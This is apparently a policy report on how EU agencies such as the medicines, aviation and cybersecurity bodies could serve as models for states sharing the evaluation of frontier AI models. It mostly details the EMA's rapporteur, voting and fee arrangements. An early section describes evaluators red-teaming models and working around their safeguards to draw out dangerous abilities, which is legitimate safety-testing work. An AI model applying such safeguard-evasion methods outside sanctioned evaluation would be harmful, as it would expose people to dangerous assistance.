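# EU agencies as models for shared evaluation of AI models: medicines, aviation and cybersecurity

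## Why states might share the evaluation of an AI model

Model evaluation means testing an AI model, and reviewing the evidence about it, to find out what it can do and what risks it poses. Governments mainly evaluate general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies build into many products. The most capable could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the Act's term for that danger is systemic risk. Britain, the United States, Japan, India and several other countries have founded national AI institutes to test such models. In the EU, this is the job of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

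These bodies mostly want to examine the same models from the same few companies. Each could do the whole evaluation itself, or they could divide one evaluation among themselves (work-sharing) or base their own decisions on another authority's evaluation (reliance). European regulators have used both work-sharing and reliance for decades with medicines and aircraft.

### What an evaluation consists of

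Evaluators first need access to the model, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of it. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Black-box testers can try only a small fraction of the inputs a model might receive, so they miss things that deeper access would reveal. Deeper access is riskier for the developer, because an outsider can use those probabilities to infer details of the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of that risk, for example by letting evaluators work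 through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers.

Time matters as much as depth. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in 2025, got one week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

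Evaluators begin designing tests with a risk model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could be used to attack a power grid. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how Britain's national AI institute works. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps to cause mass harm, so evaluators test a stand-in and then have to show that it is a fair one. The kind of test that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions that a second AI model grades against experts' marking schemes. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often to break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to extract dangerous help. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only, for instance, a search engine.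 These studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm, but they take so long that no institute can do them for every risk. The British institute writes its methods and a draft of its report before it receives a model, so that design work does not use up the testing period.

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a safeguard that made it refuse. Elicitation means removing such obstacles until the score reflects what a determined user could get out of the model. Evaluators rewrite prompts, train the model on similar tasks, connect it to software and try to get round its safeguards. They also want a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Evaluators can also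 overstate a model's ability by tuning it on the tasks they then score, so they usually keep the two sets of tasks apart. The AI Security Institute has called elicitation "part science, part craft", and finds that methods that work on one model often work badly on another, which makes it harder to write one procedure for many laboratories to follow.

In 2024 the institute planned to run its tests in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggested a marked increase in a worrying ability, a further one to two weeks of manual work would follow, and a large increase would lead to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The weakness of this plan is that a false negative in the automated tests would end the process before anyone looked harder. The institute said it was still an open question how far quick tests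 can replace slow ones.

Interpreting the results requires a baseline, since a score of 60 per cent means little unless it is compared with how experts, novices or earlier models do on the same tasks. It also requires a threshold, fixed in advance, above which the score counts as dangerous. Somebody can decide how to respond only once both are in place, and the options range from doing nothing to requiring extra safeguards or withdrawing the model from the market. Moving from scores to decisions is the least developed step. In 2024 the institute considered the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

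### Why few states can do all of this alone

Most of the EU's 27 member states are unlikely to match Britain's spending on AI evaluation individually. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and *AI oversight* (2026), an opinion article in Mint, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The British government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even the United States spends much less, as its comparable body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Member states would also find it hard to hire the staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the supply of independent evaluators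 who can assess the most advanced models as very thin.

Computing costs are one reason to share evaluations, but they are easy to exaggerate. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models. That is roughly $14,000 a model, which any government could afford. However, the test covers only one ability, and the cost recurs with each new model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running standard tests has stayed flat or risen over time. Although the price of any given level of performance has dropped steeply, newer models are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning.

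States can save money by sharing human baselines, the expert results with which AI models are compared. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human specialists, who cost $9,123 per attempt on average, including salaries, against $282 for the best AI model. A human baseline can be reused for every later model that takes the same test, so if ten institutes each recruit their own experts for the same tasks, they pay ten times for nearly the same result.

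Developers, and lately their home government, control access to models, so a state cannot secure it with money alone. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement. This had changed by September. Anthropic did not give the institute the successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, and the institute's director wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October Britain's AI minister said that the institute was again testing the latest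 generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that those who rely on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The EU received Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

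Britain's access to AI models rests on voluntary agreements, which a company can let lapse. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to demand access, backed by a market of 450 million consumers. The best reason for a small state to join a shared system may be that the system can demand access that the state alone could only request.

Developers would also benefit from a common format for results. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expects that without one, companies would prepare a separate package of evidence for each jurisdiction. He proposes a standard summary that states the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods and the risks examined, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could judge whether a European evaluation meets its needs.

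States also have reasons not to share evaluations. Different teams find different faults, so if every state relies on one evaluation, they will all miss the same ones. Christoph accepts the value of diverse methods and wants to standardise only the reporting, which partly addresses this problem but gives up some of the saving. Secrecy is a harder problem, because good risk models draw on intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, and the AI Security Institute restricts such material even among its own staff. A state with its own AI industry may also prefer to develop its own evaluators, even if that costs more.

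### Five functions that a shared system must assign

A state's role in a shared evaluation can be large or small. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the resources it runs on, and shows that different people often hold the two. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them, using their own scoring instruments. The published record gives no sign that Kenya could have repeated the evaluation on its own.

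To compare whole regulatory systems, it helps to divide the work more finely into writing the method, testing, reviewing, deciding and paying. The table shows what each function covers and who performs it when the British institute tests a model before release.

| Function | What it covers | In a British pre-release test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Choosing risks, tests, scoring rules and thresholds | The institute |
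| Testing | Drawing out the model's ability and running the tests | The institute, on models that developers supply voluntarily |
| Reviewing | Checking the results and judging what they establish | The institute's research directors and outside advisers |
| Deciding | Settling what must happen to the model | The developer |
| Paying | Covering staff, computing and expert time | Mainly the British government |

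Reviewing an AI model takes different resources from testing one. A reviewer can work from documents, including the developer's own test reports, and may never use the model. A tester needs computing power, secure premises and the developer's cooperation. A country with ten good specialists could therefore review models competently long before it could run a full set of tests.

Who pays for an evaluation can affect how its other functions are carried out. Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly on free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this altered any result, but they worry that evaluators who depend on a provider's resources have a motive to avoid findings that might lose them further support. They also found that, of twelve African evaluation projects, none that controlled its design but not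 its resources was more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the link is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

### EU agencies and the limit on what they may decide

An EU agency is a public body with its own legal personality, created by EU legislation for a specific, usually technical task. It is separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes legislation and takes many of the binding decisions that apply it. Typically the member states and the Commission both sit on an agency's management board, and national authorities, such as medicines agencies or civil aviation authorities, supply experts for its committees and working groups. In some fields the agency advises the Commission, which makes the decision, and in others the agency decides itself. The AI Office is part of the Commission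 and uses the Commission's powers, so it is not an agency.

The distinction matters legally because of a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Commission's forerunner, left the running of a scheme that subsidised imported scrap to bodies under private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges it had to pay, and on 13 June 1958 the Court of Justice ruled on the limits of such delegation. In a passage highlighted in the case note *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021), the Court contrasted "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can check against objective criteria, with powers that leave a wide margin of discretion. Delegating executive powers of this kind changes little, but delegating wide discretion transfers responsibility, because the delegate's choices replace those of the responsible institution.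 The judgment has governed the delegation of power in the EU for more than sixty years (Patrin, 2021), and lawyers have argued about it for much of that time.

The Court applied the test to a modern agency on 22 January 2014, in case C-270/12. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had received the power to restrict short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope of buying them more cheaply later. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul that power, arguing, among other things, that it gave ESMA very wide political discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General on the danger of agencies becoming "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

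The Court rejected every argument the United Kingdom made. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), lists the limits on ESMA's discretion. The agency could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border implications, and only where national authorities had done nothing or not enough. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Court concluded that the law defined the powers precisely and that judges could review their use. *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014) records that this satisfied the requirements of Meroni.

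Meroni limits an agency's discretion, not the importance of its decisions, and ESMA's measures can bind markets across the whole EU. For AI models, this probably means that an agency could run and review tests without much legal difficulty. But as long as there is no agreed threshold for how much risk is too much, restricting a model because its risks outweigh its benefits involves the kind of open judgement that Meroni reserves for the responsible institution. The safer reading is that the Commission would have to make that decision. If legislators could write thresholds precise enough for a court to check, an agency might be able to apply them.

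Within this limit the EU has assigned the five functions in very different ways. The European Medicines Agency relies heavily on others, since assessors from national authorities write the scientific assessment and the Commission takes the final decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is centralised. Its own staff examine aircraft designs, and it has the power to issue the type certificate, which states that a design meets the safety requirements. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts certification schemes and supports national authorities but leaves the testing and certifying of products to others, so it comes closest of the three to an agency that shares little more than a method.

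## How the European Medicines Agency assesses a medicine through national rapporteurs

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can send one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). If the Commission authorises the medicine, the authorisation is valid in every member state and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Regulators call this route the centralised procedure, but EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) restates that the agency's legal responsibility is to coordinate scientific resources that the member states make available to it.

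Companies do most of the testing, including the laboratory work and clinical trials, and assessors from different states share the work of judging the results. An AI evaluation that worked the same way would need another arrangement for tests that the developer should not run alone.

| Step for a new medicine | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The committee's chair, with proposals from agency staff | A rapporteur and a co-rapporteur from different countries |
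| Check of the application | Agency staff | An application that is ready to assess |
| Assessment | Two teams of national assessors | Reports and questions for the company |
| Comment | Peer reviewers and the other committee members | Further questions |
| Answers | The company | Explanations or further analysis |
| Opinion | The committee | A recommendation for or against |
| Decision | The Commission | A legally binding authorisation or refusal |
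| Publication | Agency staff | A public assessment report |

### Who sits on the committee

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) prepares the agency's opinion on each medicine. Each member state, whatever its size, appoints one member and an alternate who votes when the member is absent. Both serve renewable three-year terms, and either can lead an assessment. The committee may appoint up to five more members for their knowledge of a particular science, for a maximum of 32 votes. Members from Iceland and Norway join the discussion and can put their positions on record but cannot vote.

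The members elect a chair from among themselves by secret ballot. The chair loses the right to vote, but the state that appointed the chair keeps its vote by sending a new member.

Governments choose the members but may not give them instructions that conflict with their scientific task, and members may not accept such instructions. Members still depend on their national authorities for staff and expertise. Each authority must also monitor the quality and independence of the evaluation it supplies, so it is the first to check its own work. An authority that wanted to influence a result could assign fewer or weaker assessors without giving any order. The main protection against this is that no country's team decides alone.

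### How rapporteurs get the work

A rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, both members or alternates of the committee, lead the assessment of each new medicine. The chair appoints them before the company applies, but no earlier than six months before the planned submission date.

Committee members apply to assess medicines as rapporteurs. Janiak (2017), in *CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur/peer reviewer appointment in the centralised procedure*, described the procedure at the time. Companies announced their plans in a letter of intent. On the Monday after each monthly meeting, agency staff sent all members a list of the medicines that needed rapporteurs, with figures on that year's appointments. Members had two weeks to rank the roles they wanted and name the assessors they would use. Staff looked for nominations from at least three national authorities for each medicine, enough to fill the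 roles of rapporteur, co-rapporteur and peer reviewer. If too few came in, they sent a reminder and then approached members who already handled similar products. Scientific staff compared the proposed teams and suggested names, and the chair chose among them on the first day of the next meeting.

EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025) keeps the main features of this routine, in which members volunteer and the chair decides. The two main criteria are the overall competence of the team and the national authority's system for checking the quality of its own work. A team needs people who can judge whether a medicine is well made, safe and effective, as well as people who can judge statistics and risk management. It should also have experience of writing assessment reports and be able to deliver them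 on time. If two teams are equally good, the chair favours an even spread of work among the authorities.

The assessment team matters more than the rapporteur who leads it. If a rapporteur leaves the committee, the successor normally takes over the existing assessors. The selection criteria favour authorities with a long record, so a small or new one may struggle to win its first assessment. The agency encourages authorities to form multinational teams partly to widen the pool.

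Before confirming an appointment, the agency checks for conflicts of interest. Committee members and experts may not have direct interests in the pharmaceutical or medical device industry that could affect their impartiality. They declare their financial interests every year, and the agency publishes the members' declarations. At the start of each meeting, they also declare any interest relevant to the agenda. Under the 2017 procedure, staff classified members as having direct interests, indirect interests or no declared interests, and checked whether any restriction applied to the medicine in question. If one did, staff and the chairs looked for someone else.

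Financial declarations do not cover a conflict that arises inside the agency. During development, a company can ask EMA which trials it should run to show that its medicine works, and a national expert coordinates the reply. If the same expert later becomes rapporteur, they partly judge their own advice. They may know the product better than anyone else on the committee, but may hesitate to criticise a trial design they once approved.

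EMA tightened its rules on rapporteurs' earlier involvement with a medicine in February 2025, after court rulings and a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. In principle, neither of the two rapporteurs may now have coordinated scientific advice on the same product. The chair can make an exception for one of them, but not both, when nobody else has comparable expertise. An AI evaluator that had helped a developer design its safety tests would face the same conflict when reviewing the results, and exceptions would be tempting because there are few specialists.

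### Two teams and one application

Agency staff first check that the application is in order. The two teams then assess the company's data and each write a report. According to *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*, teaching material from EUPATI, a European organisation that trains patients in how companies develop medicines, each report gives the team's judgement of the medicine's effects, sets out the uncertainties and limitations of the data, and identifies questions the company must answer. Most assessors come from the rapporteur's authority, though some may come from other authorities.

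EUPATI describes the two teams as working independently of each other, but under the rules of procedure the committee can choose to have the co-rapporteur write a critique of the rapporteur's report instead of a full separate report. A co-rapporteur who writes a critique reads the evidence after the rapporteur has selected and ordered it, and is more likely to catch a weak argument than a problem the rapporteur never mentioned. Writing two full reports takes more work, but it allows the teams to disagree about which problems matter.

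Even two full reports are based on the same application. If a company designed a trial badly or left something out, both teams start with the same gap, and a second review cannot fill it without a new trial. Repeating a test on an AI model takes days or weeks instead of years, so a second institute could rerun the most important tests itself, which would be a stronger check than reviewing the first institute's results.

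The agency appoints one rapporteur instead of two for a generic, which is a copy of a medicine already on the market. It prefers to appoint the same person for further copies of the same substance so that they are treated consistently. In March 2025 it also began trying out a single rapporteur for some biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. The second team is therefore mostly reserved for products with new evidence. Regulators of AI models could similarly distinguish new models from small updates, but they would first need a reliable way to tell which updates are small.

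The committee can also appoint one or more of its members as peer reviewers, who check that the scientific argument in the assessments is sound and clear. All the other members can comment and add questions after consulting colleagues in their own countries, so an application on which two countries write reports can get some attention from all 27. These extra readers cost much less than extra assessment teams because they start from a finished analysis, but this also means that their view of the medicine depends largely on the rapporteurs' work.

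The agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which deals with the safety of medicines in use, appoints its own rapporteur to examine how the company plans to manage risks after the medicine goes on sale. For gene and cell therapies, a specialist committee leads the assessment and drafts the opinion, and two members of the main committee act as coordinators.

Once the members have discussed the reports and comments at a meeting, the company receives the questions. The present limit for the scientific assessment is 210 days, not counting the days the company spends preparing its answers, a pause that regulators call a clock stop. The pause gives the company time to fill gaps without using up the assessors' time. A company can therefore wait much longer than 210 days for an opinion, and the limit is a better guide to the regulators' workload than to when patients will get the medicine.

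If the rapporteurs disagree or the committee remains unsure, the committee can send the draft reports to a scientific advisory group, a panel of outside specialists in the relevant disease. It can also put critical points to one of its working parties, which are standing groups of experts on subjects relevant to many medicines. Rapporteurs may consult organisations of patients and health professionals if the committee agrees.

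Under an arrangement EMA calls OPEN, a regulator outside Europe that is assessing the same medicine at the same time can send an expert to the committee. The expert's organisation must first have a confidentiality agreement with EMA, and the expert must meet the same standards of independence as other participants. The expert can describe how their regulator's assessment is going and answer questions, but has no part in the decision, and the committee's reports must reflect only its own view. National AI institutes that are wary of giving up their own judgement could use a similar arrangement to learn from one another's work, provided that they are free to share what developers have told them.

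### What the agency's own staff do

The agency's staff, called the secretariat in the rules, run the procedure. They arrange meetings, keep minutes, track deadlines and pass messages between the company and the rapporteurs. They also give national assessors legal, technical and scientific support. They can attend all the committee's meetings but cannot vote, and they leave the original scientific assessment to the national teams.

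The agency's staff also influence the assessment. In the routine that Janiak described, the chair chose rapporteurs from a list that staff had proposed. After the rapporteurs' teams finish, staff write the committee's own assessment report based on the teams' reports. They also work with the chair to keep each opinion consistent with earlier ones. Permanent staff are well suited to this because the rapporteurs change from one medicine to the next, and a national team may know little about how another team treated a similar drug two years earlier.

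The central body in this model therefore edits and organises assessments, and has some scientific knowledge of its own. It needs enough specialists to recognise a poor assessment, but not enough to assess every medicine. The committee, not the staff, formally judges the quality and format of the reports.

### The vote and the Commission's decision

Before the committee reaches an opinion, the company can ask to explain its case in person or by video. Members may not draw conclusions in front of the company's representatives, but at the end of the scientific discussion the company learns which way the committee is leaning, before any formal vote. A company that expects a negative opinion can then withdraw its application. If it applies again, the chair makes new rapporteur appointments and does not automatically reappoint the earlier teams.

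During the assessment, only the rapporteurs are supposed to deal with the company. The minutes of their meetings go to both of them and to the secretariat. Other members should avoid contact with the company and must report any that takes place.

The committee tries to agree without a vote. If it cannot, a favourable opinion needs support from more than half of all members entitled to vote, whether or not they attend. With 32 members, that is 17 votes. Members can vote only for or against, and if a medicine falls short of the majority, the opinion is negative.

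If 16 members support a medicine and 9 oppose it, the opinion is still negative. The quorum is two thirds of the 32 members, or 22, and at a meeting of exactly 22 a medicine needs support from more than three quarters of those taking part. The rule puts the burden of persuasion on the medicine's supporters. That makes sense for an authority that worries more about approving a harmful product than about delaying a useful one, though patients who have no other treatment may well weigh the two mistakes differently.

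Members who disagree with the majority must give their reasons in writing. The agency appends these reasons to the opinion with the members' names and makes them public. Readers can then see how close the decision was and the best case against it. The practice also puts pressure on the majority, whose report will appear beside the objections. A drawback of naming dissenters is that a member who expects criticism at home may prefer to go along with the majority.

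EMA sends the opinion to the Commission, which takes the legally binding decision, in line with the Meroni limit on agencies' powers. By then the committee has done most of the weighing of benefits against harms, and the Commission has no rapporteurs of its own. But because the Commission takes the decision, a politically responsible institution is answerable for the result.

EMA then publishes a European public assessment report on the medicine, even if it was refused. For refusals, it also publishes questions and answers for the general reader. EUPATI gives a limit of 67 days from receipt of the opinion. Publishing refusals helps regulators elsewhere that rely on EMA's work, because they can learn as much from the reasons for a refusal as from the reasons for an approval. AI institutes would find full publication harder, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone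 to use it.

### Re-examination and the case of lecanemab

A company that disagrees with an opinion can ask for a re-examination. The committee must appoint a different rapporteur, and a different co-rapporteur if there was one the first time. They have at most 60 days, and the clock cannot be stopped. If the company asks the committee to consult a scientific advisory group, the committee must seek further expertise.

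The new rapporteurs consider only the points that the company raised and the scientific data available when the committee adopted its first opinion. The rapporteur from the safety committee normally stays the same, unless the refusal was based on risk management. The whole committee then votes again, so the body that adopted the first opinion also judges the new analysis.

The committee's first opinion on lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was negative. After a re-examination under new rapporteurs, it gave a positive opinion, and the Commission later authorised the drug.

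Under the rules, the company could not rely on a new trial in the second round. The change must therefore have come from weighing the same evidence differently, perhaps in response to the company's arguments, or from limiting the drug to patients for whom the balance of benefit and harm is better. A new team can help with both, because it has less reason to defend a report it did not write and may find it easier to ask whether a medicine that is unsuitable for the patient group as a whole would suit some of those patients.

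Factors other than the new rapporteurs can contribute to a reversal. The company chose which points to reopen and had read the committee's objections before it argued them again. A single member can also change the outcome, because a medicine with 16 votes out of 32 fails and one with 17 passes. A reversal does not prove that the first teams made a mistake. When competent people can disagree about how much benefit justifies how much harm, a second team's answer may be different but no better. Finding out how much of a reversal is due to the new team would require comparing the two sets of reports and the minority opinions, which is a good reason for publishing them.

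Re-examination can also correct excessive caution much more readily than excessive optimism. A company will ask for it when the committee has refused a medicine or restricted its use, but has no reason to ask when the committee has been too generous.

When a safety concern leads regulators to formally review a medicine that has already been through the centralised procedure, EMA gives priority to the rapporteurs who already handle it. They know the medicine best, which may matter most in an urgent review. However, they may then lead a review of their own earlier judgement, while a company that contests a refusal is entitled to new rapporteurs. For AI models, wrongly clearing a dangerous model is probably a worse mistake than wrongly refusing a safe one. If a shared evaluation borrowed re-examination from medicines, it would be better to let national authorities, and not only developers, ask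 for a new team.

### The reform of committees and deadlines

A new regulation has become law and will soon replace the one that governs EMA and this procedure, along with separate regulations on medicines for children and for rare diseases. The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement on the reform on 11 December 2025. The Council adopted its position on 28 September 2026, and Parliament gave final approval on 25 November (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026).

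The two acts, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European research network for children's medicines. Until then the existing committees and the 210-day limit remain in place, and Loyens & Loeff note that transitional rules cover procedures that have already begun. Some parts apply at once, including measures to strengthen EMA's cooperation with regulators outside the EU, as Infosalus' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports.

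The reform cuts EMA's committees for human medicines from five to two. It keeps the main committee and the safety committee, and ends the separate committees on advanced therapies such as gene therapy, on medicines for children and on medicines for rare diseases. The old committees could also be counted as six, because a chart in DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, includes a committee on herbal medicines in the old structure.

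The main committee and the agency will take over the specialist work. For medicines for rare diseases, the main committee will draw on experts in working parties. The agency will agree with companies on how to study a medicine in children, and the main committee will check, where appropriate, that they have kept to the plan. This moves some work from a committee of national experts to the agency, although national assessors will still lead the assessment of new medicines. The Commission will select representatives of patients and health professionals to join the main committee.

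The time for the scientific assessment falls from 210 days to 180, or to 150 for medicines on the accelerated route. For medicines of major interest to public health, the agency will also be able to review data in phases, as they become available. EMA argues that the simpler structure makes the shorter deadline possible and frees experts to advise companies before they apply. This is plausible for medicines that now involve several committees, because each handover takes time. A gene therapy for a rare childhood disease, for instance, can involve all five committees.

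An ordinary medicine that passes through few committees has less to gain from the merger, but its assessors lose the same 30 days. Since the committee meets about once a month, the cut removes roughly one meeting from the timetable. The two national teams will still have to read an application of the same length. The loss of the specialist committees could also weaken the review of unusual medicines if working parties have less authority than a committee that adopts its own opinions. Results that could settle either concern will not be available until 2029 at the earliest, and much will depend on how many assessors the national authorities can spare and how evenly they divide the applications.

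## How the medicines network pays for and spreads the work

The European Medicines Agency employs about 1,000 people, but the assessors who judge medicines work for more than 50 national authorities. EMA can call on over 5,000 experts through these authorities. Committee members volunteer to act as rapporteurs, so the supply of assessors depends on whether their authorities have suitable staff to spare. EMA pays for each assessment, and it lets an authority that cannot staff a whole team supply part of one.

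### Fees and the share that reaches national authorities

Companies pay most of the cost. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), charges for its services supplied 91 per cent of its €600 million budget, and the EU budget about 8 per cent. EMA charged €544 million in fees that year and paid 43 per cent of that, €234.7 million, to national authorities.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024) has governed these fees since January 2025. It replaced flat rates with fees based on the cost of the work and merged two older fee laws. When the Commission proposed the reform in December 2022, the Council of the EU noted that it also had to keep the agency and the national authorities financially sustainable.

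In August 2025 EMA's executive director halved the application fee for a sleeping sickness medicine on public health grounds, a reduction of €357,600, so the full fee would have been €715,200. Over the whole year EMA collected about €63 million in fees for new human medicines and paid national authorities €44.9 million, roughly 70 per cent, for assessing them. At that rate, about €510,000 of a full fee would go to the rapporteurs' national authorities. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the €63 million is the total after EMA reduced fees for some applicants.

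EMA also pays for work that companies get free. The standard fee for designating a product as a medicine for a rare disease is €20,000, but EMA waives it in full. It handled 241 designations in 2025 and paid national authorities €1,900 for each. It also paid them €4.7 million for work on plans to study medicines in children, which is also free for companies. The money for this has to come from EMA's other fees and the EU budget.

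National authorities receive the same payment for a given type of procedure, whichever country does the work. An assessor's time costs more in Sweden than in Bulgaria, so a payment that barely covers the cost in Sweden may leave a surplus in Bulgaria. If only money mattered, the countries with the lowest wages would be the keenest to assess medicines. Several of them do very little, which suggests that a shortage of trained people holds them back more than a lack of incentive.

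Once a medicine is on the market, its owner pays an annual fee, which in 2025 averaged about €228,000 for a medicine approved on a full set of its own data and about €57,000 for generics and similar products. EMA passed €84.6 million of its annual fees to national authorities, nearly twice what it paid them for assessing new medicines. An authority that wins an assessment can therefore expect an income for as long as the medicine stays on sale, which helps it keep its staff when few new applications arrive.

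A rapporteur's national authority receives the annual income only if the medicine is approved, so in the long run it gains more from approval than from refusal. The second team and the committee's vote make it hard for one authority to act on this incentive, and no rapporteur takes the final decision. Still, if developers' fees paid for a shared evaluation of AI models, it would be safer to pay evaluators only for the evaluation, so that none of their pay depends on the model's release.

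Fees can reflect costs only if the costs are known, and EMA has little data on assessors' time. For major changes to authorised human medicines, ten rapporteurs' teams reported an average of 277 hours, and three co-rapporteurs' teams reported an average of 135. EMA warns that the sample is too small to be representative, and it gives no hours for new medicines, the costliest type of assessment.

### Teams from several countries

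A rapporteur can recruit assessors from other national authorities to form a multinational assessment team. EMA's *Multinational assessment teams* (2025), a guide for rapporteurs, traces the idea to a Baltic consortium of nine countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland and Sweden. The scheme began around 2013. EMA opened it to co-rapporteurs from every member state and in 2015 extended it to rapporteurs, to veterinary medicines and to the scientific advice that companies seek during development.

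A member who wants to lead an assessment first works out what expertise it needs, then uses EMA's list of the specialists each country can offer to find partners before submitting a bid. If the bid succeeds, the authorities agree in writing who will do which part and what percentage of the payment each will get. At least a month before the company is due to apply, the lead sends EMA a letter with the percentages, and EMA later pays each authority directly. EMA does not prescribe a split, is not a party to the agreement and does not settle disputes about it.

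The lead authority is responsible for the quality of the whole report and for managing conflicts of interest and confidentiality across the team, including people it does not employ. This makes accountability clear, but it gives the lead a reason to choose partners it already knows, so newcomers may find it hard to get a first invitation.

Stricter rules apply when a team continues after approval, for example to assess a new use of the medicine. The application is divided into five parts (manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, clinical pharmacology, efficacy, and safety), and each part goes to only one authority. The lead always receives 10 per cent of the payment, and the other 90 per cent goes to the authorities whose parts the new application affects.

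Suppose a team has weighted quality at 25 per cent, laboratory and animal studies at 25 per cent and clinical work at 50 per cent. The company then applies for a new use and submits new animal and clinical data but no new manufacturing data. The authority that assesses the animal data gets a third of the shared money, the clinical assessors get two thirds, and the authority responsible for quality gets nothing because it has nothing to assess. EMA fixes the weights for each medicine so that it can automate the payments. A team therefore cannot renegotiate them when an application is unusually hard.

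Splitting an application this way lets a country with two good toxicologists and no statisticians do useful work. But only one authority in the team examines each part in depth, so any second review has to come from the co-rapporteur or the rest of the committee.

Around 2017 Citeline's *EMA's Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States* reported that almost all eligible countries had taken part in the scheme and that EMA regarded it as a success. Yet only about 10 per cent of the applications submitted in 2015 involved a multinational team. A country counts as a participant after assessing one part of one application, so the number of participating countries is a poor measure of how much work they share.

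### Which countries do the work

Payments are a good indicator of how the work is spread, because EMA pays for every role and pays team members directly. The table shows what authorities in 12 countries received in 2025, in millions of euros. The totals include payments for veterinary medicines, inspections and scientific advice.

| Country | Assessing new human medicines | Share of annual fees | All payments |
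|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.4 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| Netherlands | 4.5 | 9.5 | 26.4 |
| Sweden | 4.4 | 9.2 | 22.3 |
| France | 4.0 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| Ireland | 1.2 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Italy | 1.1 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Croatia | 2.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Malta | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Romania | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bulgaria | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Cyprus | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| All 29 countries paid | 44.9 | 84.6 | 234.7 |

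Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden together received 34 per cent of the money. Adding France, Denmark and Austria brings the share to 54 per cent, so six countries did more than half of the paid work. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg and Romania together received less than 1 per cent, although about one in twelve EU citizens lives in those five countries.

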